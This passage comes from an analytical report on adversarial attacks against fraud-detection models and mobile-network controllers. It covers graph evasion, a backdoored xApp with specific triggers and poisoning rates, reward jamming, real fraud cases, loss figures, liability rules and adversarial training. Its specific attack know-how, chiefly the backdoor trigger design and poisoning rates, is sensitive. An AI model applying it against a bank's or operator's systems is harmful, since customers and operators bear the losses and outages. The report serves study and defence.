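where the sum runs over the gang's accounts and each one adds 1 if the model still flags it. MonTi trains a surrogate on the original graph and some of its labels, then uses it to pick out existing accounts near the gang that would be useful to link to. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, designs the features and links of all the new accounts together. Most earlier methods added one account at a time and gave each the same number of links. MonTi can give one account many links and another only a few, and it beat the earlier methods on five real graphs.

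This is an evasion attack, because the gang adds its accounts after the model has finished training. It would become poisoning if the bank later retrained on a graph in which those accounts counted as legitimate.

The graphs came from spam reviews, fake news and medical-insurance fraud, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a bank. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the whole original graph. Much of a review site's graph is public, but a gang of money mules sees only its own payments. The gang also has to get each new account past the bank's identity checks. Making links is easier, since anyone can send a small payment to an account whose number they know.

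*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026), which is closer to banking, examines whether adding or removing transactions can make a graph model miss money laundering. MonTi's graphs allow only one link between two accounts, but real accounts may exchange many payments with different dates and amounts. The newer attack uses a table that connects each payment to its sender and receiver, so repeated payments stay separate and the attacker can still use gradients. It also keeps the pattern of short cycles, in which money returns to where it started, statistically unchanged, because the altered payments might otherwise be easy to spot.

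### A hidden rule in an xApp

An operator that buys an xApp from another company may have no control over how that company trained it. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, studied a supplier that plants a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning controller. The controller divides 50 resource blocks among three slices, and its reward depends on the share of requested capacity that each slice receives. The backdoor makes the controller give the mobile-broadband slice only three blocks whenever a trigger appears in the KPMs.

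One trigger combined 19 connected phones with a power headroom, or spare transmission power, of 15. The training data contained cells with 1 to 20 phones, but never 19, and the headroom was always 0 or 31. Lacava and colleagues chose values within the normal ranges, hoping an anomaly detector would overlook them. A second trigger used impossible readings, such as a negative throughput.

During training, the attacker writes the trigger into some of the observations and changes the reward so that three blocks looks like the right answer. The team tried two methods, TrojDRL and SleeperNets. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets sets the change after each training episode ends, based on what happened in it.

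Changing a reward by a fixed amount can fail to change what the controller learns. In a simplified example, giving a slice the 30 blocks it needs earns a reward of 1, while giving it three earns 0.1. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for giving three raises that reward to only 0.3, so the controller still learns to give 30. An attacker who checks the rewards first can make the bonus large enough that giving three earns more.

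The table shows how often the first trigger produced the attacker's chosen decision.

| Share of observations poisoned | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1% | 0.4% |

The second trigger gave almost the same results. SleeperNets failed with 0.5% of the data poisoned, was highly effective at 1%, and failed again at 25%. Lacava and colleagues aren't sure why. The controller may have learned to ignore the altered measurements, or it may have started giving three blocks with or without the trigger. An operator would probably reject a controller that did that, so an attacker gains nothing from poisoning as much data as possible.

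The researchers then ran a poisoned xApp on Colosseum, a large emulator in which real radios exchange signals under simulated conditions. About 21 seconds into the test, they switched on the trigger. The broadband slice's allocation fell from around 30 blocks to three, and the phone's download speed fell by 87% on average. The allocation occasionally jumped back up because about one trigger in eleven had no effect. The test had only one phone, although the paper describes the 87% drop as a loss of network performance.

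The attacker needs access twice, first to train the model and later to put the trigger into its input, either on the E2 link or in the RIC's shared database. Someone with only the second kind of access could instead try an evasion attack on an xApp that has no backdoor. The backdoor was more reliable, working about 90% of the time, while the best precomputed change made with a surrogate model produced the attacker's chosen decision in the power-saving rApp 69% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two controllers do different jobs.

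A dishonest supplier could also write the same rule as ordinary code, which would be simpler and work every time. A backdoor in the model is harder to find, because someone reading the program sees only numerical weights. Normal tests would also miss it unless the trigger came up. But a cell with 19 phones is not unusual, so if the headroom in a live network also took values between 0 and 31, the trigger could occur by chance and reveal the backdoor.

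### Jamming the reward

Someone outside the network can also interfere with learning by jamming transmissions so that the controller's reward falls. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulate this attack on a cell whose controller chooses which of three slices to serve in each time slot and keeps learning as it works.

The cell has 11 resource blocks, and the jammer can disrupt up to five of them per slot. To meet its service level agreement, a slice needs a minimum average speed and a minimum share of successful requests over the last 20 slots. The last two columns below follow from the published settings.

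| Slice | Blocks needed | Chance of a request per slot | Requests that must succeed | Average requests in 20 slots | Failures it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | 5 | 0.6 | 85% | 12 | 1 |
| Low-latency | 3 | 0.4 | 95% | 8 | 0 |
| Sensors | 1 | 0.3 | 80% | 6 | 1 |

The jammer is itself a reinforcement-learning program. It earns a point for each transmission it spoils, which it detects from the short signals that phones send when data fails to arrive. It can jam up to five blocks, enough for either broadband alone or both of the other slices, which together need four. Jamming broadband in every slot would spoil 0.6 transmissions per slot on average, while jamming the other two would spoil 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. This matches the reported result that the low-latency and sensor slices failed to meet their agreements at similarly high rates, while broadband suffered little.

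That calculation assumes the jammer commits before it knows which slices are active. In the paper, it can observe how many blocks are available. If it could see how many were free after the controller chose, it could work out which slices were transmitting, because every combination of 5, 3 and 1 gives a different total. It would then jam broadband whenever broadband was alone, and spoil about 0.95 transmissions per slot. At least 42% of broadband's requests would fail, far more than its agreement allows. This might explain an inconsistency in the paper, which also reports that violations stayed high in all three slices during the attack.

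The jammer may not mislead the controller at all. The three slices together need nine blocks and the cell has 11, so capacity never runs short and the right policy is to serve every request. Even under that policy, the low-latency and sensor slices would fail for as long as the jammer hit them. The strict agreements also magnify the damage, since one failed low-latency request normally puts that slice in breach until the failure drops out of the 20-slot window.

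The controller's reward in each slot is

r = Σ wₖsₖ − 2 × (number of slices in breach)

where sₖ is 1 if slice k's request succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the weights wₖ are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With every request served, the average is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.61. If the jammer keeps the two smaller slices permanently in breach, it falls to 0.36 − 4 = −3.64. Nearly all of that drop comes from the penalties for broken agreements, and none of it requires a bad decision by the controller.

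The jammed reward also gives the controller little signal to change its behaviour. It earns no reward whether it serves a jammed slice or leaves it out, and unused blocks have no value in this simulation. Because the rewards are equal, the controller might stop serving those slices. This would do no extra harm during the attack, when their transmissions are failing anyway, but it would do harm if it continued after the jamming stopped.

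The recovery results are therefore the best evidence of whether the attack misled the controller. After the jamming stopped, violations in the broadband slice quickly fell to zero, the other two slices took longer, and the reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked. Tashman and Cherkaoui conclude that the attack did no permanent damage and that the controller relearned how to allocate capacity. But the agreements themselves build in some delay, because even a perfect controller would need up to 20 slots to clear the old failures from the record. Only a longer delay would point to relearning.

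The study has no run that separates the two effects. A simple one would use the same jammer against a fixed rule that serves every active slice. Any additional violations by the learning controller would then come from what it had learned. The comparison would be more informative in a cell with only eight blocks, where the controller has to leave out a slice whenever all three are active, which happens in about 7% of slots. A controller that had learned to leave out the low-latency slice under attack might keep doing so after the jamming stopped.

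## Have such attacks happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals have fooled machine-learning systems at real banks, but the clearest cases involve software that checks a new customer's face, not models that score payments for fraud. Many frauds involve no adversarial attack. A thief may make a payment that the model happens to score as low-risk, or may trick a person so that the model's answer no longer matters. Outsiders can't easily tell such frauds from attacks on a model, because the police and the press usually report arrests and losses, not how the software reached its decision.

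### Faces made to match

Banks that open accounts online often ask for a selfie and a photo of an identity document, then use software to compare the two faces. In March 2026, a court heard that a Dutch man had opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names by using doctored images of his own face, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The security company Brside reports that the images blended his features with each victim's ID photo, and that an Amsterdam court sentenced him in June to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. This was an evasion attack on the face-matching software. Without knowing how many attempts failed, we can't tell how often the check could be beaten.

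In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people on suspicion of using at least 21 lost identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts. Thirty of the applications succeeded, according to *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025), a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 15 of those, the group had used AI to merge the scammer's face with the cardholder's. In the other 15, it had simply replaced the photo on the card with the scammer's.

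The face-matching model may have been right in those 15 cases, since the selfie and the card did show the same person. The mistake was to accept the card. An industry representative told the South China Morning Post that Hong Kong's banks had no official photos to check it against. The police account doesn't identify the method used in the 14 failed applications, so it's unclear whether merging faces worked any better than swapping the photo.

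In an earlier Hong Kong case, AI seems to have made little difference to whether loan applications succeeded. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reported that a group submitted up to 90 applications between September 2022 and July 2023, and that lenders granted four. Fox News reported that at least 20 of the applications used AI and that one of those succeeded. The other three successes came from about 70 applications without AI, so the success rate was roughly one in 20 with or without it. The comparison is imprecise, because the two outlets disagree about how many bank accounts the group opened (54 or 20).

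Some groups have allegedly moved far more money. Hong Kong police arrested 22 people suspected of laundering more than HK$190 million, and the group allegedly used AI to alter identity-card photos, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. Another group allegedly laundered HK$274 million through accounts at digital banks and used pre-recorded footage to pass their face checks, according to Mok's *3 arrested in Hong Kong, mainland Chinese operation targeting money launderers*. These totals don't show how many times a model failed.

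Spanish police arrested a man over 38 alleged attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks. His target was a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to sign documents online. His face-changing software failed briefly and his real face appeared on camera, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026).

The Dutch and Hong Kong cases are also relevant to payment fraud, because the MonTi attack on graph models needs new accounts. They show that a small group can sometimes get dozens of accounts past a bank's identity checks, though each account's payments still have to pass the bank's fraud model.

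### SIM cards that behave like customers

Phone companies have faced similar imitation for more than a decade. When a call arrives from abroad, the local operator normally collects an international fee. A SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards, can avoid this fee by receiving the call over the internet and redialling it as a local one. If the international fee were 10 cents a minute and a local call cost 2 cents, the people running the box and the carrier that sent them the call would share the 8 cents a minute they saved.

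Operators look for SIM cards whose activity doesn't look like a person's, such as cards that only make outgoing calls or never leave one cell. *Use of SIM Boxes to bypass interconnect communications* (2023), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, warns that SIM boxes can simulate human behaviour to avoid detection. For example, they can leave their cards idle for part of the day or add texts and incoming calls. The text dates from 2015, and the 2023 edition changed only the logo.

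In *Battle of Wits*, Kouam, Viana and Tchana (2024) reviewed 94 SIM-box products from 12 manufacturers and tested five devices. They found settings that imitate customers' traffic, movements and contacts. Using these settings against a detection model is an evasion attack, and the equipment is sold openly.

To measure the effect, Kouam and colleagues mixed simulated SIM-box cards with about 21,000 legitimate users. The users' calls came from a real operator's records, but their movements were simulated. The table compares cards that did not imitate human users with cards that used every kind of imitation. Each model classified the cards using one day of activity.

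| Detection model | Plain cards caught, of 200 | Imitating cards caught, of 200 | Precision against imitating cards | Imitating cards caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 88% | 64% | 82% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 99% | 41% | 88% | 0% |
| Neural network | 99% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 97% | 14% | 37% | 0% |

The random forest held up best against 200 imitating cards, as it had in the Milan experiments on bank transfers. When there were only 50 such cards, none of the models detected any of them, perhaps because so few examples among thousands of customers gave the models little to learn from.

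But imitation was expensive. The cards stopped working at night and kept to a daily limit on calls, so the box had to refuse most calls. Kouam and colleagues conclude that the fraudsters would make money only in the long term. The cards were also easier to detect when monitored for a week instead of a day.

Fraudsters may also be corrupting the data that operators use to train fraud detectors. Operators often find SIM boxes by placing test calls, and the SIM cards they catch become training examples. Kouam and colleagues cite research that fraudsters deliberately let test calls expose some cards with crude calling patterns. A model trained on those cards would learn to detect crude fraud and might miss subtler fraud. This would be a poisoning attack without access to the operator's data, but the evidence here is second-hand.

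SIM-box fraud is well documented. Murynets, Zabarankin and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis and detection of SIMbox fraud in mobility networks*, studied it in hundreds of millions of call records from a large US operator. But there is no measurement from a live network of how many boxes escape detection because they imitate people.

Police seizures don't show that such attacks have happened outside the laboratory. In October 2025, a European operation seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active SIM cards, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. Investigators linked the network to about 3,200 frauds in Austria and Latvia. But the network supplied phone numbers for scams such as phishing, and Europol's statement doesn't indicate that the network imitated ordinary callers to evade a detection model.

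### What stolen cards reveal about a fraud model

Criminals get answers from banks on a large scale by testing card numbers. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes enumeration attacks, in which software makes many small online purchases to guess or confirm card details. Visa, which sells a tool for detecting these attacks, reports that they affected more than 750 card issuers and 2,000 merchants in the first half of 2024. Tested accounts had 22 times the usual fraud rate. Of the tested accounts that suffered fraud, a third had their first case within five days of an approved test.

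Other criminals wait before spending with stolen cards. The autumn 2025 edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* found that, in two collections of stolen card data, 85% to 93% of the accounts had been tested at least 12 months earlier. Visa thinks criminals delay on purpose, then spend quickly before banks' controls can respond. Some of the delay could be the time it takes to sell the data.

An approved test shows that the card works and that a payment of that size at that shop can get past the bank's checks. FRAUD-RLA learns from this kind of feedback. A refusal is less informative, because the expiry date may be wrong or someone may already have reported the card stolen. Visa's figures cover attempts to find working cards, but they don't show whether anyone uses the results to work out how a fraud model classifies payments. On this evidence, card testing is ordinary fraud that could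 also support an attack on a model.

Banks seem to be keeping up with enumeration attacks. Visa blocked 13% more of them in the second half of 2025, while the losses fell 16% from a year earlier, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). The rise in blocked attacks could reflect more attempts, better detection or both.

Even a bank's own records may not show whether a thief attacked its model. In the toy fraud model, a €1,200 daytime transfer to a new payee scores −0.1 and passes. The record looks the same whether the thief worked out the limit or picked a round number. A cluster of successful frauds just under the limit would also be weak evidence of an attack, because the bank would have blocked larger ones.

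The refused payments are more informative. If the same thief tries €2,000, then €1,600, then €1,200, the bank can see that someone is adapting to its answers. But a person can do that by hand, without a surrogate model or any knowledge of machine learning. Public crime figures usually lack this detail, so they can't show how common this behaviour is.

### Taking over the phone number instead

In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move a customer's number to another SIM card. The criminal then receives the security codes that the customer's bank sends by text, and the customer may lose money because of the phone company's mistake.

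The British fraud-prevention service Cifas recorded nearly 3,000 unauthorised SIM swaps in 2024, up 1,055% in a year (*1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps*, 2025). Cases grew by another 38% in 2025, according to Cavaglieri's *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*. In the first half of 2026 they were 402% higher than a year earlier (Cifas, *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, 2026), and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* gives the number as 4,109.

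Recent growth was slower than the 402% figure suggests. Together, the figures imply about 800 cases in the first half of 2025 and 3,300 in the second, so most of the increase came before 2026. The 4,109 cases in the first half of 2026 were about a tenth of the account takeovers that Cifas recorded in that period, and less than 2% of all its fraud cases.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received only 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025. This doesn't mean the crime is rarer in the United States, because the American figure counts complaints to the FBI, while the British one comes from cases that companies file in a shared database.

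Cavaglieri describes attackers who repeatedly failed the phone company Lebara's security questions but still got a customer's details changed. They took over two bank accounts and a PayPal account and spent about £3,500, which the customer later got back. A Vodafone customer waited ten days to recover her number, and in the meantime criminals intercepted codes from her bank.

A SIM swap doesn't require an attack on a fraud model, but it can still give the model a false input. If the toy model subtracted 3 for a correct text-message code, the €2,000 night transfer that scored 2.5 and failed would score −0.5 and pass. If the bank treats the code as a separate check, the swap gets the attacker past that check without changing the model's score. Public accounts of SIM swaps rarely specify which arrangement the bank used.

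A criminal can also bypass the model by deceiving someone with the authority to pay. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive. A phone call, apparently from a senior lawyer, confirmed it. The chairman believed the message and told the finance department to arrange a series of foreign transfers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026).

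According to Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026), the bank sent €95 million, and about €36 million of it was still missing in September. Both reports rely on two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The fraudsters used AI for the impersonation, but they fooled a person rather than a model. More broadly, Visa sees criminals increasingly persuading customers to approve payments themselves as stolen card details become harder to use.

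### Would anyone notice an attack on a live network?

None of these cases involves a deliberate attack on a model that steers traffic or divides a mobile network's capacity. SIM boxes come closest, because they can overload individual cells, as GSMA warns. An application that reads the load on such a cell would receive accurate measurements of traffic from fake customers. But the fraudsters want cheap calls, so any effect on the application would be accidental.

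Such attacks are probably rare, especially on xApps, because deployment is limited. An attacker who could alter an application's data might also have simpler ways to disrupt the network.

Attacks could also go unreported. An operator might have no duty to tell the public about one that only slowed some customers' connections, and might not recognise it as an attack. In the *Rogue Cell* simulation, false reports raised the average number of phones on one cell from about four to eleven. An engineer could easily blame that increase on a bad setting. If each attack had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that none of five independent attacks did.

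Unexplained faults are not always attacks. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, not a cyberattack, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, including some at banks and airlines.

An operator would need to compare records from different places to tell the two apart. If someone altered a measurement on its way to an xApp, the cell's log would differ from the copy in the RIC's database. If the cell itself reported a false measurement, those two records would match, and the operator would have to check them against measurements from phones or neighbouring cells.

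## What do the attacks cost, and who pays?

No official statistic shows how much money criminals have taken by fooling fraud models. Banks sort their losses by how the thief got the card or what story the victim believed, and telecom operators sort theirs by type of scheme. A payment that a thief designed to fool the model therefore goes into the same category as one the model would have approved anyway. The published totals still show how much money is at stake and what a drop in detection might cost.

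### Card, bank and telecom losses

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, counting losses by card issuers, merchants, and the acquirers that handle payments for shops and cash machines. Zeng and colleagues' FraudBench paper takes this figure from the Nilson Report (2025), a card industry trade newsletter. The total was 1.2% lower than in 2023, although card spending and withdrawals grew slightly to $51.92 trillion, according to Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* (2025). Fraud therefore took about 6.4 cents of every $100. The 2025 figure was not yet out in January 2026, but Nilson Report expected the rate to have fallen again (*Darwinium fights cyber fraud from generative AI*, 2026).

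British banks publish more detail. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from their trade body, UK Finance, puts fraud losses for 2025 at £1.28 billion. Unauthorised fraud, where someone other than the customer makes the payment, accounted for £703.4 million. The other £576.4 million was authorised fraud, where a fraudster tricks the customer into sending the money. In the first half of 2026, losses totalled £659.5 million, 8% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million, while authorised losses rose by 22% to £316 million.

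Most of the attacks that researchers have tested on payment models would count as unauthorised fraud, because the attacker has a stolen card or controls the victim's account. In that category, the average loss per case of fraud with stolen card details online, by phone or by post fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and other customer checks with driving down the average loss. The trend would also fit evasion, because a thief would send small payments to keep the fraud score low, but UK Finance's explanation doesn't require an attack on a model.

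Authorised fraud can also look like an attack on a model. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't seem unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. The simulated attacker in the Milan experiments raised amounts in much the same way. But a scammer may start small just to win the victim's trust, and the effect on the bank's model may be unintended.

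A December 2025 report by the European Banking Authority and the ECB, cited by The Payments Association (2026), put fraudulent credit transfers at €2.5 billion and the resulting losses at €2.2 billion. In the United States, losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $16.6 billion, according to ASIS International. More than $11 billion of the 2025 losses came from complaints involving cryptocurrency, so the total is a poor measure of the fraud that banks' models miss.

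The newest industry survey of telecom fraud is the Communications Fraud Control Association's *Global Fraud Loss Survey 2025 Report*. It put losses at $41.82 billion in 2025, up from $38.95 billion in 2023, according to *The telecom fraud landscape in 2026*, a blog post by the vendor TNS. The schemes include calls to numbers that earn the fraudster a share of the charge, and missed calls that tempt people to ring back an expensive number. An attack that deprives a network slice of capacity doesn't steal money, so its cost probably wouldn't appear in a fraud survey.

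### Why the bigger totals don't help

Other estimates are much larger. Payments Dive (2026) reports that Nasdaq Verafin, which sells security services to banks, put worldwide losses from bank fraud and scams in 2025 at $579.4 billion. A forecast by the consultancy Juniper Research, quoted by Ifrim (2026), rises from $23 billion in 2025 to $58.3 billion by 2030. Verafin's figure for 2025 is about 25 times Juniper's, so the two firms can't be counting the same thing.

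Even one organisation's estimates can vary greatly from year to year. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance put consumers' annual losses at $1.03 trillion in its 2024 report and $442 billion in the next one. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%* asks why nobody celebrated the drop. At least one of the estimates was probably badly wrong, since scammers are unlikely to have lost more than half their income in a year, especially when authorised fraud in Britain was rising.

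None of these totals counts attacks on models separately either. Verafin's head of fraud product strategy told Payments Dive that AI is in everything everyday fraudsters do, but that it's hard to put a number on it. Any such number would also include cloned voices and well-written phishing messages, which fool people rather than models. Multiplying a forecast of all fraud by a guess at the share that involves attacks on models wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

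### The bill, item by item

The best figures for the cost of running fraud controls come from Britain, where refund rules that began in October 2024 forced banks to strengthen their controls. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, estimated that the rules cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, on top of the refunds. The estimate is scaled up from 17 firms' answers, and some of the spending might have happened without the rules. The estimate covers scams rather than attacks on models, but a bank under attack would have to pay for similar work.

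| Cost | Public figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | £659.5 million, UK, first half of 2026 | All payment fraud, whatever the cause |
| Refunds | £205.7 million, UK, first half of 2026 | Tricked customers only; already part of the stolen money |
| Fraud detection and prevention | £31–42 million a year, UK | Extra spending linked to the refund rules |
| Claims, disputes and reporting | About £13–14 million a year, UK | Extra spending linked to the refund rules |
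| Review staff and retraining | No separate figure | Some of it is probably in the detection spending |
| Wrongly blocked customers | No figure in money | Frontier found more friction but didn't price it |
| SLA penalties and outages | No figure for attacks on network models | No such attack is publicly known |
| Fines | Around A$50 million or more, Australia | A legal maximum for breaking scam rules, not a typical fine |

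Adding these items together would not give a correct total. A refund moves a loss from the customer to the bank, so including both the theft and the refund would count the same money twice.

The missing figure for wrongly blocked customers matters most, because a bank can always catch more fraud by blocking more people. Frontier found that stronger controls seem to have interrupted more payments, mainly ones that firms considered risky, such as transfers to crypto exchanges. The number of payments over Britain's instant transfer system kept growing, so the interruptions haven't visibly driven people away, but that growth doesn't show how much the delays harmed the customers who had to wait.

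### When detection falls from 80% to 60%

An invented example shows how the costs interact. A bank handles 10 million honest payments a year and 10,000 fraud attempts of €1,000 each, so the attempts total €10 million. Its fraud model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of the honest payments. The bank holds every flagged payment until a reviewer checks it. Each review costs €6, and the reviewers are always right.

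Attackers then learn to disguise their payments, and detection falls to 60%. Fraud losses rise from €2 million to €4 million. The bank lowers its decision threshold until it catches 80% again, but it now flags 0.6% of honest payments.

| | Before the attack | Attack, same threshold | Attack, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 8,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Fraud losses | €2,000,000 | €4,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
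| Honest payments held up | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Payments to review | 28,000 | 26,000 | 68,000 |
| Cost of reviews | €168,000 | €156,000 | €408,000 |
| Fraud losses plus reviews | €2,168,000 | €4,156,000 | €2,408,000 |

The lower threshold removes nearly all of the attack's cost to the bank, leaving the year's total only €240,000 higher than before the attack. But the bank also holds up another 40,000 legitimate payments, and the customers who made them may miss a train or lose a purchase. The last row doesn't include these harms to customers. If each hold takes 20 minutes of a customer's time, the extra holds take more than 13,000 hours.

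Whether the bank lowers the threshold depends on how much of the fraud it has to pay for. Let *s* be the bank's share of the losses and *c* what it loses, for example in future business, each time it holds up an honest customer. Compared with leaving the threshold alone during the attack, lowering it saves the bank money if

s × €2,000,000 > €252,000 + 40,000 × c

The €252,000 is the cost of 42,000 extra reviews. A bank that bears all the fraud losses saves money by lowering the threshold unless each wrongly held payment costs it more than about €44 on top of the review. If it bears half the losses, that limit drops to about €19. If it bears only a tenth, the extra reviews alone cost more than the bank would save, so it does better financially by letting the fraud through and leaving its customers with most of the loss.

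Real banks work on a much larger scale. UK Finance reports that the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted. Attempts therefore totalled about £2.38 billion, and each percentage point of detection was worth about £24 million. If detection had fallen from 70% to 60%, losses would have risen by about £240 million, or a third. But that would take a successful attack on the whole industry, and each experiment attacked models of a single bank or dataset. The 70p also includes fraud stopped by fixed rules and alert staff, and those defences might still work after an attack on the model.

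### When a network slice breaks its promise

If an attack caused a slicing controller to make bad decisions, the mobile operator's direct cost would come from its service level agreements. These often require the operator to credit the customer's bill when service falls short, and the amount depends on how the contract measures the shortfall.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital pays €10,000 a month for a network slice with a minimum speed, and the operator promises to meet that speed 99.9% of the time. If the operator falls short, it credits the hospital 10% of the monthly fee, or 25% if it meets the speed less than 99% of the time. In a 30-day month, the slice can be too slow for 43 minutes without any penalty. An attacker who slows the slice below the minimum for half an hour therefore costs the operator nothing under the contract. Two hours would cost the operator €1,000,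 and eight hours would cost €2,500.

The hospital's losses could be far larger if doctors couldn't reach their patients' scans, and the hospital bears those losses unless the contract covers them. Other phone customers might get slow service without any credit, since ordinary subscriptions rarely guarantee a minimum speed at all times.

This also limits how well an operator can estimate financial losses from the slicing experiments. Many of the brief failures that counted as breaches in the simulated jamming attack would not breach a contract that averages performance over a month, and the simulation's penalty can't be converted into euros.

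### Who refunds a tricked customer in Britain

British banks refund almost all card fraud, according to UK Finance. For authorised fraud, where the customer sent the money, the main rules have since October 2024 required the sending and receiving banks to split refunds of up to £85,000 per claim equally. Neither bank can avoid paying by showing that its fraud model worked properly.

The bank may deduct up to £100 from a refund, and it can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rules don't cover payments to crypto exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that from October 2024 to March 2026, banks refunded 88% of the money lost in claims that the rules cover. They rejected 3% of claims for lack of care. Frontier puts refunds at 65% of *all* confirmed scam losses, up from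 54% before the rules, with individual firms ranging from 21% to 94%.

Making banks pay seems to have changed their behaviour, as expected from the invented example. Frontier found that the monthly value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year, and that receiving banks in particular had a new reason to look for fraud. UK Finance reported a 19% rise in authorised fraud in 2025, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the payment was made. Investment scams can take years to be discovered, so many of those in the 2025 figures probably began before the rules took effect.

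It's harder to say how much of the fall the rules caused, because they applied to every firm at once and left Frontier with no comparison group. Frontier points out that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. This could be because those firms had the most to gain from better controls, but firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

Telecom operators pay nothing under these rules. In the first half of 2026, 16% of authorised frauds started on telecom networks, but these accounted for 33% of the money lost, according to Business Quarter. That is about £4,700 a case, compared with £1,300 for frauds that began online. UK Finance, which represents the banks that currently pay, wants telecom and technology companies to contribute financially. But an operator couldn't necessarily have stopped a scam that started with a phone call. Mobile networks already send banks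 real-time signals to help them spot scams.

The rules may change, though probably not yet to make telecom operators pay. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The topics include unresolved claims and yearly data on the services that fraudsters use to reach victims, but not a charge on telecom operators. The government plans to merge the regulator into the Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator keeps its powers until Parliament passes the necessary law, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026) reported in late November.

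### Shared liability elsewhere

Singapore, Australia and the EU have each taken a different approach, and all three ask something of telecom operators.

| Scheme | Who pays | What telecom operators have to do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK refund rules | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Nothing | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | The bank if it broke its duties; if not, the operator if it broke its own; otherwise the customer | Accept texts that display a company's name only from authorised firms; block texts with known phishing links | In force since December 2024 |
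| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Businesses that failed in their duties, through a complaints process | Take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams | Passed in February 2025; duties depend on the government designating each sector |
| EU payment services reform | The bank, if the fraudster posed as the bank or its fraud prevention fell short | Cooperate with banks against impersonation | Provisional agreement in November 2025; needs formal adoption and a transition period before it applies |

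The Singaporean and British schemes barely overlap. Singapore's covers phishing, where a customer gives login details to a fake website and the thief makes the payment. It excludes scams in which customers send the money themselves, the only kind the British refund rules cover.

Suppose a thief phishes a customer's login and makes the €1,200 daytime transfer that passed the toy fraud model. A British bank would normally refund the customer, because the customer didn't authorise the payment. A bank in Singapore has to monitor accounts for fraud in real time but doesn't have to catch every theft, so the customer would bear the loss if the bank had met its duties and the operator had filtered texts as required.

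Under Australia's approach, it is harder to say who pays, because the answer may depend on what counts as a reasonable step. A bank might have failed in its duty if it ignored a well-known attack, but not if the attack was new. To settle a claim, someone would have to work out how the payment got past the model. The bank holds most of the evidence for this, including any refused payments that led up to the loss, and the customer can't see it.

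The four schemes deal with scams and payments, so none would compensate a subscriber whose connection slowed because someone fed false measurements to an xApp. That subscriber would have to rely on the phone contract or general telecom law.

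## Which defences work, and at what price?

Adversarial training, which adds disguised frauds to the training data, can strengthen a fraud model. In FraudBench, it helped a neural network, but many banks use boosted trees instead. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) tested it on boosted trees with real card payments. Nearly all the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection and so had a commercial interest in a good result.

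### Training on disguised payments

The method starts with an ordinary fraud model and a sample of known frauds. A program tries to disguise each fraud by changing details that a thief could control, such as the amount, the time or the card. After each change, it recalculates the bank's features and the model's score. It keeps the changes that lower the score most. The disguised payments then go into the training data, still labelled as frauds. The model learns from them, the program attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats until performance levels off.

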